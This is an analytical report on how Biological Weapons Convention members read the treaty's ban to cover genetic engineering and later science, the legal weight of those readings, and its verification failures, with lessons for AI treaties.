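# How the Biological Weapons Convention's ban was read to cover new science, and what that offers AI treaties

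## What does the treaty ban, and what have its members said about new science?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Most of the world's states have joined, with 183 members as of March 2021 (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021, *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*). Diplomats wrote the treaty when genetic engineering had barely begun, and its definition of the ban has not changed since. But most of the members' review meetings have ended with a declaration that the ban extends to new science.

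Whether a treaty like the BWC bans a technology its drafters had never seen is a separate question from whether anyone can tell if states are keeping the ban. The BWC's members have answered the first question repeatedly, but they have never agreed on a system of verification, meaning procedures such as declarations and inspections for checking whether states keep the treaty. Anyone drafting a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would face both questions.

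### Article I

The basic ban sits in Article I, which is two short paragraphs long. Each member undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or the weapons and equipment for using them. (Use itself is missing from the verbs, a gap that members addressed in 1996.)

Article I does not define "agents" or "toxins". In ordinary usage, a biological agent is a bacterium, a virus or something similar that causes disease, and a toxin is a poison of the kind that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxins do not multiply or spread from person to person, so they belong to chemistry as much as to biology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 also covers them. The CWC lists ricin and the shellfish poison saxitoxin by name (Pearson, 2002, *Relevant Scientific and Technological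 Developments for the First CWC Review Conference*).

The next phrase, "whatever their origin or method of production", means the ban covers a toxin that a chemist assembles in a laboratory as well as one extracted from a plant. The article's punctuation leaves some doubt about whether the phrase also applies to the microbes listed before the toxins. On a strict reading, it does not. The doubt matters little in practice, because nothing else in Article I limits biological agents to natural ones, and members later removed it by applying the phrase to both agents and toxins.

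Members may not hold agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which the article says include prophylaxis (the prevention of disease) and protection. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. It applies to any agent or toxin, however it was made.

Doctors, for example, inject minute amounts of botulinum toxin to relax muscles in spasm, and a drug company that keeps enough for its patients holds a lawful stock. If a government laboratory made the same toxin by the same process, but built up thousands of times more than the country's patients could ever need and had no other peaceful use for it, the state would be in breach of Article I because it could not justify the quantity.

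Because the ban covers "types" as well as "quantities", a state might hold only a small sample of a bacterium and still be in breach, if that strain serves no peaceful purpose in any amount. The exception for protective purposes allows defensive work, such as growing a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine or a detector against it.

Revill and colleagues call the criterion an "intent-based" definition. That is fair shorthand, but the wording sets a slightly different test, which is whether a state has a peaceful justification for what it holds. Good intentions would not excuse a stockpile of toxin too large for any peaceful use. The later Chemical Weapons Convention makes both requirements explicit by exempting a toxic chemical only if its holder intends it for permitted purposes and keeps types and quantities consistent with those purposes.

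The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use the banned agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no minimum quantity and no exception for peaceful purposes, so even a single bomb built to scatter anthrax is banned. Because the ban depends on what the equipment is designed to do, it covers a crop sprayer that an army has rebuilt to spread a pathogen but not a farmer's ordinary sprayer.

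A list of banned agents would have worked badly. Many of the microbes that could be used in weapons are also used to make vaccines and diagnostic tests, so a flat ban on them would also have applied to people who study and treat the diseases. A list would also have gone out of date, and a state that discovered or built a microbe missing from it could have developed that microbe lawfully until the other members agreed to add it. Pearson credits the general purpose criterion with covering "all biological agents and toxins, past, present and future". The drawback of this breadth is that Article I sets no fixed limit, such as a number of grams, for judging a stock.

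### What the review conferences declared

The drafters also provided for new science in Article XII, which called for a conference in Geneva, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was working. The review had to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article required only one conference, but members have chosen to keep holding them, normally every five years. Nine have taken place since 1980.

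At a successful review conference, members adopt a final declaration that covers the treaty article by article. This requires consensus, so a single state can block it. A statement in the declaration about what an article means, or how members should carry it out, is called an additional understanding. It doesn't change the treaty's text, and lawyers can argue about how binding it is.

These statements rest on less scientific review than Article XII might suggest. Before the first conference, the organisers asked the treaty's three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which kept its official records) for a background paper on new science, and invited other members to comment. Later conferences have also had background papers. But Revill and colleagues, drawing on their experience of the four conferences before 2021, conclude that members "have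 never really undertaken a systematic in-depth review" of science at these meetings. The statements on coverage are therefore best understood as diplomatic agreements about what the treaty's text means, rather than as findings of a technical inquiry.

Seven of the nine review conferences agreed on a statement about new science. The Fifth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002) and the Ninth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) contain no final declaration.

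Pearson compares the declarations of 1980 and 1986, which contain the earliest wording, with later ones. The later official texts are in the *Final Document* of the Third (1992), Fourth (1996) and Sixth (2006) BWC Review Conferences, and in the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011). Alan Duncan (2017), a British minister, summarized the 2016 outcome for Parliament.

| Conference | Members' wording on new science | Change from the previous declaration | Source |
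|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I "has proved sufficiently comprehensive" for recent developments | First statement | Pearson |
| 1986 | Article I "applies to all such developments" in fields including genetic engineering | Names fields; adds synthetic analogues of toxins | Pearson |
| 1991 | Agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" | Adds "or altered" | Third BWC Review Conference |
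| 1996 | Agents and toxins "as well as their components" | Adds components, molecular biology and genome studies | Fourth BWC Review Conference |
| 2001–02 | None | No final declaration | Fifth BWC Review Conference |
| 2006 | All developments "in the life sciences and in other fields of science" that are relevant | Replaces the list of fields | Sixth BWC Review Conference |
| 2011 | Same as 2006 | Notes a standing agenda item on science | Seventh BWC Review Conference |
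| 2016 | Same range of sciences, for developments "that have no peaceful purpose" | Known here from a minister's paraphrase | Duncan |
| 2022 | None | No final declaration | Ninth BWC Review Conference |

In their cautious 1980 statement, members said they believed Article I had so far kept up with recent developments. They expressed no view about future developments and named no field of science.

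Six years later they went much further, in two paragraphs that Pearson labels "apprehensions" and "scope". In the apprehensions paragraph, members acknowledged worries about the misuse of microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and affirmed that Article I applied to all such developments. They put "inter alia" (among other things) before the list, so the three fields were examples, and leaving a field off the list did not exempt it from the ban. In the scope paragraph, they affirmed that the treaty covers natural and artificially created agents and toxins, as well as "synthetically produced analogues" of toxins, meaning laboratory-made molecules that resemble a natural toxin.

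Members did not repeat the 1986 sentence on analogues in the Article I section of their declarations in 1991, 1996, 2006 or 2011. They kept the broader formula about origin and method of production throughout, so the omission is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about analogues.

In their 1991 declaration, members added the words "or altered". This left no room for dispute over whether a natural bacterium with one changed gene was natural or created from scratch, since it is not quite either. Members also affirmed that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans.

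The 1996 declaration added the components of agents and toxins to the treaty's stated scope, and added molecular biology and applications of genome studies to the list of fields. Members also wrote the types-and-quantities test into the sentence that states the scope. Read alone, the 1986 and 1991 versions of that sentence affirmed that the treaty covers all agents, which would include a vaccine maker's cultures.

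### The Prague workshop and the end of the list

By 2001 the list of fields had grown once and seemed likely to grow again. From 31 May to 2 June that year, participants at a workshop in Prague under NATO's science programme considered which advances the Fifth Review Conference should mention. According to Pearson, they wanted wording with no "perceived omissions or exclusions" that a state might exploit.

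The participants began with the 1996 list and added neuroscience, then bioinformatics and databases, then proteome studies (research on the full set of proteins in an organism) and the techniques derived from them, and then biological control in animals and plants. They then recognised that an ever longer list could become unworkable and proposed the broader term "life sciences" instead.

Any list of examples has the same problem. Each field that drafters add makes the fields they leave out a little more noticeable, even if the list begins with "inter alia." Members must also renegotiate the list whenever science advances, and any one of them can block a change.

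The Prague workshop still used examples to settle likely doubts about what its general term covered. Its draft followed the term with a sentence confirming that genomics, proteomics, bioinformatics and some other subjects "are covered". For the scope paragraph, the workshop suggested a similar sentence on prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) and bioregulators (natural substances that control functions of the body).

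The Fifth Review Conference agreed on no declaration. In 2006, members adopted a sentence that was shorter and broader than the Prague draft. They reaffirmed that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences and in other relevant fields of science, and gave no examples. The sentence clearly resembles the Prague proposal, but this does not prove that the negotiators took the term from there. Adding other fields was sensible, since a weapon might just as well depend on an advance in materials or computing as on one in biology.

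In 2011, members kept the 2006 sentence and added only a note that they would discuss science at their annual meetings from 2012 to 2015. *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), a working paper from that year's Seventh BWC Review Conference, reprints the 2006 text before the new proposals. Working from the last agreed text helps explain why the wording changes so little between conferences.

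### What the statements added to the 1972 text

Most of the statements confirm what Article I already covered. A bacterium with an engineered gene is a biological agent, so the general purpose criterion would have applied to it in 1975 without any declaration. The criterion would also have covered agents described by the words "or altered" and every field that members named. From 1986 on, members mostly "reaffirmed" that the ban applied, which suggests they thought they were restating a rule.

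The declarations mattered more where the treaty's 1972 wording is vague. Article I has no definition that would settle whether a synthetic molecule that resembles ricin, but that no plant has ever made, is a "toxin", or whether a single gene or a fragment of a protein is an "agent". Members agreed that the ban covers both, in their 1986 statement on analogues and their 1996 statement on components. Article I also does not specify who or what the victim must be, but members' statements on plants and animals made clear that the ban extends to crop diseases.

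Article I bans agents, toxins and weapons. Members did not add to that list, although the 2006 sentence, taken literally, applies the article to the life sciences as a whole. An advance in genomics comes under the ban when someone uses it to make an agent without a peaceful justification, or to build a device for spreading one. If Duncan's paraphrase is accurate, members made this limit explicit in 2016 by referring to developments without a peaceful purpose.

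In August 2026 Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs a BWC working group, told delegates about recent reports that AI had helped to design viruses "not previously seen in nature", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of the declarations from 1980 to 2011 mentions AI in its section on Article I, but the 1972 text is enough to bring such viruses under the types-and-quantities test, because a virus is a biological agent whatever tools were used to design it. The 1986 phrase "artificially created" makes this harder to contest. The ambassador, however, feared a gap between what the technology can do and states' ability to understand it and prevent its misuse, which no wording about coverage can close.

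### The declarations missing from 2002 and 2022

The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, a few months after negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the treaty had collapsed. Its drafting committee met 13 times without producing an agreed declaration, and on 7 December members adjourned until November 2002. When they returned, they could not agree on an article-by-article review, as Revill and colleagues recount, and settled for a programme of annual meetings. The conference set five topics for these meetings, including national laws, the security of dangerous microbes and codes of conduct for scientists. It reached no agreement on the scope of Article I. Members therefore made no new statement on science between 1996 and 2006, the decade in which researchers published the first human genome sequence.

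In 2022 members failed on the last day to agree on the text of the political declaration and the article-by-article review, according to *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) by Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings. When the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether members agreed to that part of the draft, no one spoke for many minutes. Then Russia, which had accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine, indicated that it could not agree. In the afternoon Bencini announced that the whole part had been removed. He reminded delegates that they had reviewed the articles thoroughly and had failed only to agree on words to describe the review.

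Guthrie suggests, in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), that losing the opening political declaration was perhaps more important than losing the review of the articles. That seems right as far as the ban's coverage goes. Article I applies whether or not members restate it, so neither loss narrowed the ban. But members did lose a chance to settle doubts about newer science together, and their 2016 statement remains the latest.

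The Ninth BWC Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism for assessing new science and advising members about it, and left the details to the working group that Meyer now chairs. By 18 August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events. They still disagreed about whether the scientific advisers should report every year or only to the review conferences. The group's next session opens on 7 December 2026, and the Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027.

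## What legal force do the understandings have, and what do they leave unsettled?

Members who want the BWC to cover something new can amend its text or agree that the existing text already covers it. Under Article XI, any member may propose an amendment. It takes effect once a majority of members have accepted it, but only for the members that have accepted it, so some members could have wider duties than others. An agreement on what the text means needs no ratification, but it can only interpret the words already in the treaty.

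### The rules on interpreting treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter, such as a judge or a foreign ministry's lawyer, starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on what the treaty means or how to apply it (Article 31(3)(a)), and the parties' later practice in applying the treaty, if that practice establishes that they agree on its meaning (Article 31(3)(b)).

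The Vienna Convention came into force only in 1980, after the BWC, but this makes little difference here because its rules on interpretation also apply as customary international law. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, says so in its 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation. Their final text is in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). States took note of the conclusions but did not turn them into a treaty, so they are expert guidance on the law.

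According to the conclusions, an agreement under Article 31(3) need not be legally binding. The parties need only share an interpretation of the treaty, know that they share it, and accept it. Lawyers call such an agreement an "authentic" means of interpretation because it comes from the parties. An interpreter still considers it alongside the treaty's text and purpose, and gives it more weight if it is clear and specific.

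### Does a final declaration count?

The International Law Commission (2018), in its commentary on conferences of states parties, treats the BWC's additional understandings as a way for members to interpret the treaty. It cites the 1991 statement on agents harmful to plants and animals as an example of how a conference's decision may embody a subsequent agreement.

A decision qualifies only if it expresses "agreement in substance" among the parties about what the treaty means. Consensus does not prove such agreement, because it means only that no state formally objected, and a state can stay silent while disliking the text. The UN's Legal Counsel advised in 2002 that a state can also join a consensus while declaring that it does not accept parts of the document. That advice arose from a dispute under the Convention on Biological Diversity, where the chair had declared guidelines on invasive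 species adopted over Australia's formal objection.

A lawyer who wanted to rely on a BWC understanding would therefore check whether states made reservations at the time and whether members have since applied the treaty in line with the understanding. States that did not attend pose a further difficulty, because the agreement has to be among all the treaty's members, of which there are 189 according to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*. An absent state's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction, but the Commission warns that courts do not readily interpret silence this way.

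One reading is that the understandings bind members only politically. Article XII provides for a conference to review the treaty but doesn't give the conference power to make binding decisions. The Commission accepts that states often intend no particular legal significance when they adopt such texts. On this reading, a government that ignored an understanding would damage its reputation but would not break the law unless it also breached the treaty's text.

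The other reading treats the understandings as authoritative interpretation. The lawyer B. M. Carnahan, whom the Commission quotes, wrote in 1987 that review conference declarations are not binding in themselves but may be "a source of authoritative interpretations". The Commission also rejects the argument that because review conferences have "no power to bind", their declarations are "only political commitments". It cites the International Court of Justice, which held in a case about Antarctic whaling that non-binding recommendations may be relevant to a treaty's meaning if states adopted them by consensus or unanimously.

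The second reading fits the statements on coverage better. They create no new duty, but they are evidence of what Article I, which is binding, already requires. A state that developed a crop disease as a weapon would breach Article I itself, and the 1991 statement would help show the breach. The political reading fits recommendations on how to carry out an article better, because these often leave states a choice.

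### The understanding on use

Article I does not mention use, so the ban on use is a good test of how far interpretation can reach. In 1996, members at the Fourth BWC Review Conference declared that using biological agents or toxins for other than peaceful purposes, "in any way and under any circumstances", is "effectively a violation of Article I". In the declaration's opening clauses, they also called use "effectively prohibited", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

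The argument behind "effectively" is that a state can hardly use an agent it has not developed, produced, acquired or retained, and that it has no peaceful justification for holding an agent for a hostile purpose. Use therefore proves an earlier breach. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but the 1996 statement is not limited to war and would also apply to a government that released an agent among its own people in peacetime.

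The argument fails to cover at least one case. Suppose a state bombed a neighbour's vaccine plant to release the cultures inside. It would have used biological agents without holding them. The 1996 statement seems to cover this, but the verbs of Article I do not, at least in their ordinary meaning, so here the understanding comes close to adding a rule.

Under the Commission's conclusions, states that agree on a reading of their treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it, not to amend it. This gives members some help. But according to the same conclusions, states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone, so an understanding that went well beyond the text would be open to challenge.

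Parties to other treaties have stretched the wording at least as far. Such readings can hold when every party accepts them, though some parties may accept them only once. In 1990 the parties to a convention on dumping waste at sea resolved that it covered radioactive waste placed under the seabed from the sea. Two scholars said this effectively expanded the definition of "dumping". The parties built on the resolution when they amended the convention's annex three years later. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste settled by interpretation how many states had to accept an amendment, after debating whether that required a formal amendment. Japan accepted the interpretation "only in this particular instance".

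The agenda in the BWC Review Conference's *Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Convention* (1996) also lists an Iranian proposal on prohibiting the use of biological weapons, separately from the review of the articles. The verbs in Article I have not changed, so the case that the BWC bans use still rests on interpretation.

### What the silence of 2022 changed

Members failed to agree on an article-by-article review in 2022, so they did not repeat any of the understandings, including the one on use. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the missing review "may trouble future talks". That is a reasonable diplomatic worry, but the missing review has little legal effect.

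The International Law Commission thinks parties can end an agreed interpretation by replacing it with another, though nobody should lightly assume that they have. If the parties later disagree, their earlier agreement normally stands, because good faith prevents a state from simply disowning expectations that a common reading has created. Failure to agree on a document is even weaker grounds for treating an interpretation as ended. The Commission quotes the arbitrators in the Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile, who held that failed negotiations "could hardly have any permanent effect" on the meaning of the parties' treaty.

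Russia rejected a whole part of the 2022 document, but it did not tell the other members that it no longer accepted a particular reading of Article I. Saying so clearly would do more harm. When an understanding rests on common practice, one party's open disavowal makes the practice much less significant from that date, although the earlier practice keeps its value. Practice also gains weight through repetition, so a long run of failed conferences would weaken the understandings somewhat even if no state disavowed anything.

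### Hard cases

Neither paragraph of Article I mentions information, although a state that uses information to make an agent may be "developing" one.

The BWC's words can cover things that nobody imagined in 1972. In a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over river traffic, the International Court of Justice interpreted the word "comercio" in an 1858 treaty. It held that when states put a generic term into a treaty meant to last a very long time, the Court must presume they intended its meaning to evolve. "Biological agents" is a generic term, and the BWC has no end date. But the Commission observes that the Court's evolving readings have stayed within the possible meaning of the text.

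**Synthetic toxins and bioregulators.** Article I covers synthetic toxins because it applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Bioregulators are less certain because they are covered only if they count as "toxins". People do not ordinarily call a substance that a healthy body makes a poison, but a bioregulator comes from a living thing and can do harm in the wrong amount, so it fits the usual idea of a toxin fairly well. Members have not adopted the sentence on bioregulators that the Prague workshop suggested. This gap matters less because the CWC covers any chemical that can harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

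A microbe altered to corrode pipes is an agent on the plain text of Article I, because it is "microbial" and the article does not specify a victim. But the members' 2006 declaration names humans, animals and plants, and a state could argue that this list is complete, since a later agreement can narrow a treaty's meaning as well as widen it. The argument is not very strong, because members named plants and animals to remove doubt about them, and the 1996 wording, "plants and animals, as well as humans", does not exclude anything else. Still, the treaty's history is about disease, and members have not settled whether the ban covers organisms that attack materials. If the microbe is an agent, the types-and-quantities test protects peaceful work, such as a student team's 2018 project that used bacteria to recover copper from electronic waste.

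Members have already disagreed about a similar case. Bijl, Cürük and Ding recall in *The INTENT Framework* that after Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from the air, Denmark and the Netherlands stated that the BWC does not cover insects. An insect that carries a disease could be a means of delivery. Whether an insect that only eats crops is an agent depends on the phrase "other biological agents", whose ordinary meaning is unclear on this point.

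**Mirror-image organisms** are hypothetical life forms built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. They would be agents, because the phrase "microbial or other biological agents" has no exception for unfamiliar chemistry and members have agreed since 1986 that artificially created agents count. Bijl and colleagues also conclude that these organisms would be agents, but they tie coverage to hostile use. That is too narrow, because a state could breach Article I by making such an organism without a peaceful justification, even if it never planned an attack.

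A genome designed by an AI system cannot infect anyone while it exists only as a file, and the members' 1996 reference to "components" most naturally means physical parts. Whether the ban covers the file therefore depends on the verb "develop". If a state's laboratory designs a genome in order to make an agent with no peaceful justification, the state has arguably begun to develop that agent before anyone has synthesised it, though the treaty does not specify how early development begins. The same file could be evidence of a breach in a weapons programme but lawful in a university's vaccine study. Sending the file to another government could also breach Article III, which bans members from helping other states to make or acquire what Article I prohibits.

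**An AI model that could help to design an agent** is not itself an agent. It might count as "equipment", but Article I's second paragraph covers only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins", and a design tool does not use them, even if it was trained specially for work on pathogens. A state that built such a model for its weapons programme could still be developing agents in breach of the first paragraph. A general-purpose model that a company sells to the public falls outside Article I, however capable it is. Article I binds states in any case, and Article IV requires them to prevent the banned activities on their territory. That duty would apply to a customer who used the model to make a weapon, but it does not make the model itself unlawful.

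### The dispute over redefining biological weapons

Bijl and colleagues consider the 1972 definition "future-proof" and want members to put it into practice. They are right that it covers AI-designed pathogens, but that does not settle the status of an AI model or of a genome held as data.

Bijl and colleagues propose rating laboratories and factories on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would average the scores and place each site in one of four tiers. A place in the worst tier could be grounds for an investigation, even without direct proof of hostile intent. The method would help define "justification", for example by asking whether a site has good reason for the quantities it stores. But it also penalises carelessness, which is not in itself a breach of Article I, and Bijl and colleagues admit that combining the two can make accidents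 harder to distinguish from deliberate violations.

Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, argue that the definition is out of date. They propose that a review conference or special meeting affirm that agents include those harmful to "inanimate entities", and that banned weapons include digital systems and computer code designed to enable the production or use of agents. Their case on materials is fair, since the treaty's text supports their reading and members have left it in doubt. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also includes threats to materiel (military equipment) among those that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover.

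Borkar and colleagues make a mixed case on computer code. In one example, a hacker alters an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machines print the code for a toxin. They see a gap in oversight, but if a state did this, the words "whatever their origin or method of production" would already cover the toxin. Their other main example is the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which disrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck. It involved no agent or toxin, so a ban on such attacks would be a new rule and need an amendment. Adding code that enables production would also go beyond the present words, which cover only equipment for using agents or toxins. And because their text keeps the phrase "designed to", it would still leave out a general-purpose AI model.

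James Giordano of the US National Defense University makes a different complaint in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025). Giordano accepts that the breadth of the general purpose criterion has helped the treaty to last, but argues that it now turns disputes into "interpretive arguments". Giordano asks when work on a technology such as high-throughput gene editing stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for a weapon, and Article I gives no general answer. Giordano overstates slightly in calling the treaty silent about the activities that lead up to a weapon, because "develop" covers some of them, but is right that nobody has agreed where development starts. Giordano proposes an annex, updated on a regular schedule, with a shared vocabulary and agreed signs of suspicious activity.

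Any proposal for new wording carries a legal risk if it fails. The Commission quotes an investment tribunal's 2005 decision in *Plama v. Bulgaria*. Bulgaria and Cyprus had tried and failed in 1998 to revise the rules on settling disputes in their investment treaty, and the tribunal inferred that the two governments did not think the existing text already had the wider meaning the investor claimed. If members asked the 2027 review conference to add materials to the definition of an agent and one state blocked the change, a government caught making pipe-corroding microbes could use the same reasoning to argue that Article I had never covered them. Members can reduce the risk by drafting the new wording as a confirmation of what Article I already covers, as they did when they "reaffirmed" its scope in earlier declarations.

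## Did the wording restrain states without verification?

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three depositaries, committed the largest known breach of the treaty. In 1986 it joined the other members in declaring that the ban applied to genetic engineering, while running a secret weapons programme based on that technology.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet military's work on biological weapons to the late 1920s. Between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to rebuild the programme around the new techniques. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that reported to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Zilinskas counts more than 20 years of violation, but the treaty became binding only in March 1975,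 so in strict legal terms the violation lasted about 17 years.

American officials were meanwhile seeking an agreed statement that the treaty outlawed weapons made with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together by scientists). According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the idea came up soon after scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the technique's safety. The Soviet programme was already under way by then.

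Kenneth Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director for science, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, according to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). Outsiders cannot check his figure because the official documents remain classified. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who were not cleared to learn about high-level decisions. The programme's existence and purpose are well established, but its exact size and the leaders' reasoning are much less certain.

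Other governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the BWC long before they had proof. In April 1979 people fell ill near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In its *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), the US Defense Intelligence Agency stated that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, but the treaty gave the United States no right to send inspectors.

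In 1986, members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about certain laboratories. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, report that the Soviet Union declared twelve sites with high-containment laboratories, four of them military, plus a military unit in Sverdlovsk that it did not have to list. Tucker counts five military institutes and 47 other facilities in the weapons complex. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the declarations did not have to include every kind of site. But the declarations relied on each state to describe its own work, and the Soviet Union had not admitted to an offensive programme.

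In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the programme and ordered its closure. That September Russia promised to give American and British visitors access to its facilities. It did not keep the promise for the military institutes, Zilinskas writes, and after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999 the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission.

### Why a purpose test is hard to inspect

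Tucker writes that the line between offensive and defensive research is "defined largely by intent". A scientist who tests a vaccine against a dangerous microbe has to grow it and study how it causes disease, and a weapons scientist needs much of the same knowledge. An inspector can take samples and count fermenters (the vessels in which companies grow microbes), but under Article I must also decide whether the state has a peaceful justification for them.

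UN inspectors met this problem in Iraq in 1997, when they found papers about the purchase of a large fermenter from Russia. Iraqi officials said they wanted it to make animal feed, a normal use for such equipment. But before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had produced two biological agents in a similar feed plant.

Some evidence points more clearly to a weapons programme. A factory line for filling bombs with a pathogen has no peaceful use, and neither does a written plan for an attack. Stocks far beyond any medical need, or false records, also count against a state. Inspectors can find such evidence, but they need access to papers and people as well as to laboratories, and a government with something to hide will resist giving it. UN inspectors had unusually wide powers in Iraq, which had just lost a war, but Iraq did not admit to its offensive programme until 1995.

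In August 1986 Douglas Feith, a deputy assistant secretary of defense in the Reagan administration, told Congress that biotechnology had overturned the view that biological weapons had little military value. President Nixon's advisers had relied on that view when the United States gave up its programme in 1969. If Feith was right, states had more reason to cheat than the treaty's drafters had assumed, and a ban without inspections was riskier.

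Meselson and colleagues disputed Feith's premise. They accepted that genetic engineering could produce new agents, but wrote that nobody had described a realistic one whose military properties differed fundamentally from those of known agents. The Soviet programme suggests that governments could believe new agents offered military advantages whether or not they did. Neither argument affects what Article I covers.

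### The protocol that failed

The drafters had considered stronger checks. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use, and Sweden sought further measures. But the Soviet Union preferred each state to rely on its own intelligence, and the United States did not press for inspections because it had decided to disarm regardless of what others did.

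After the Cold War, members tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of government experts called VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 to examine possible measures. A special conference considered their report in September 1994 and set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. Dando and Whitby (2024) recount in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* that the members wanted measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible". Those aims conflict, since inspectors can establish less when their access is limited.

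The draft protocol had the same basic design as the CWC. States would declare relevant facilities, and international staff would visit some of them and investigate complaints. The negotiators adapted the details to biology and focused on making states' activities more open, so that confidence would build over time.

Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, explained to Congress why they could not promise much more: small amounts of a biological weapon can matter militarily, and a state can produce them quickly. She still supported a protocol as a way to strengthen confidence in compliance, according to testimony published by International Information Programs, a US government information service.

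The next US administration decided that this was not enough, and on 25 July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *A Biological Imperative*. He argued that it "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would endanger military and commercial secrets. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* reports that American officials also feared the draft would create a false impression that an international body could verify the ban, and that developing countries objected to export controls they thought discriminated against them.

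The first US objection has some merit. A visit that finds nothing suspicious cannot prove that a country has no hidden laboratory, and a government might use the clean result to deflect suspicion. But the protocol's supporters had argued that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and more expensive, not that they would provide such proof. Mahley did not really answer that argument in his statement.

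The rejection also did not show that verification was impossible. In 2010 Mahley wrote that senior US leaders had never made the protocol a priority. Government agencies studied other countries' proposals closely enough to criticise them, but did not do the work needed to develop alternatives. When members met in November 2001, four months after the rejection, the United States instead offered nine voluntary measures, most of which states would carry out through their own laws. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, doubted that these would do enough about governments that cheat. That criticism is fair, because a government running a secret programme is unlikely to enforce its laws against itself.

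### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Without a protocol, a member that suspects another has two formal routes. Under Article V, members consult one another, and since 1980 any member has been able to call a meeting to do so. Under Article VI, a member can complain to the UN Security Council, and the others must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has had separate authority to look into reports that someone has used biological weapons, but not into suspicions about what a laboratory is making.

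Russia invoked Article V on 29 June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Only Cuba had done so before. Russia alleged that the United States was paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States had supported 46 Ukrainian facilities, through a programme set up in the 1990s to secure or dismantle former Soviet weapons and related materials. It also describes a meeting that September at which American and Ukrainian officials gave detailed presentations on the laboratories' work, which includes tracking disease and developing diagnostic tests. The US representative, Kenneth Ward, called Russia's use of the procedure an abuse, and 42 other members rejected or dismissed the allegations.

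Russia said the explanations had not satisfied it, and in October it became the first member to invoke Article VI. On 2 November the Security Council voted on Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

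Russia's allegations about the Ukrainian laboratories were weak. Russia had itself received help from the same American programme for years, and it had made similar claims about a laboratory in Georgia. Experts and diplomats from 17 countries visited that laboratory in 2018 and dismissed the claims. Yet the BWC's own procedures produced no finding on the Ukrainian laboratories, and a well-founded complaint against a permanent member of the Security Council could also end without one.

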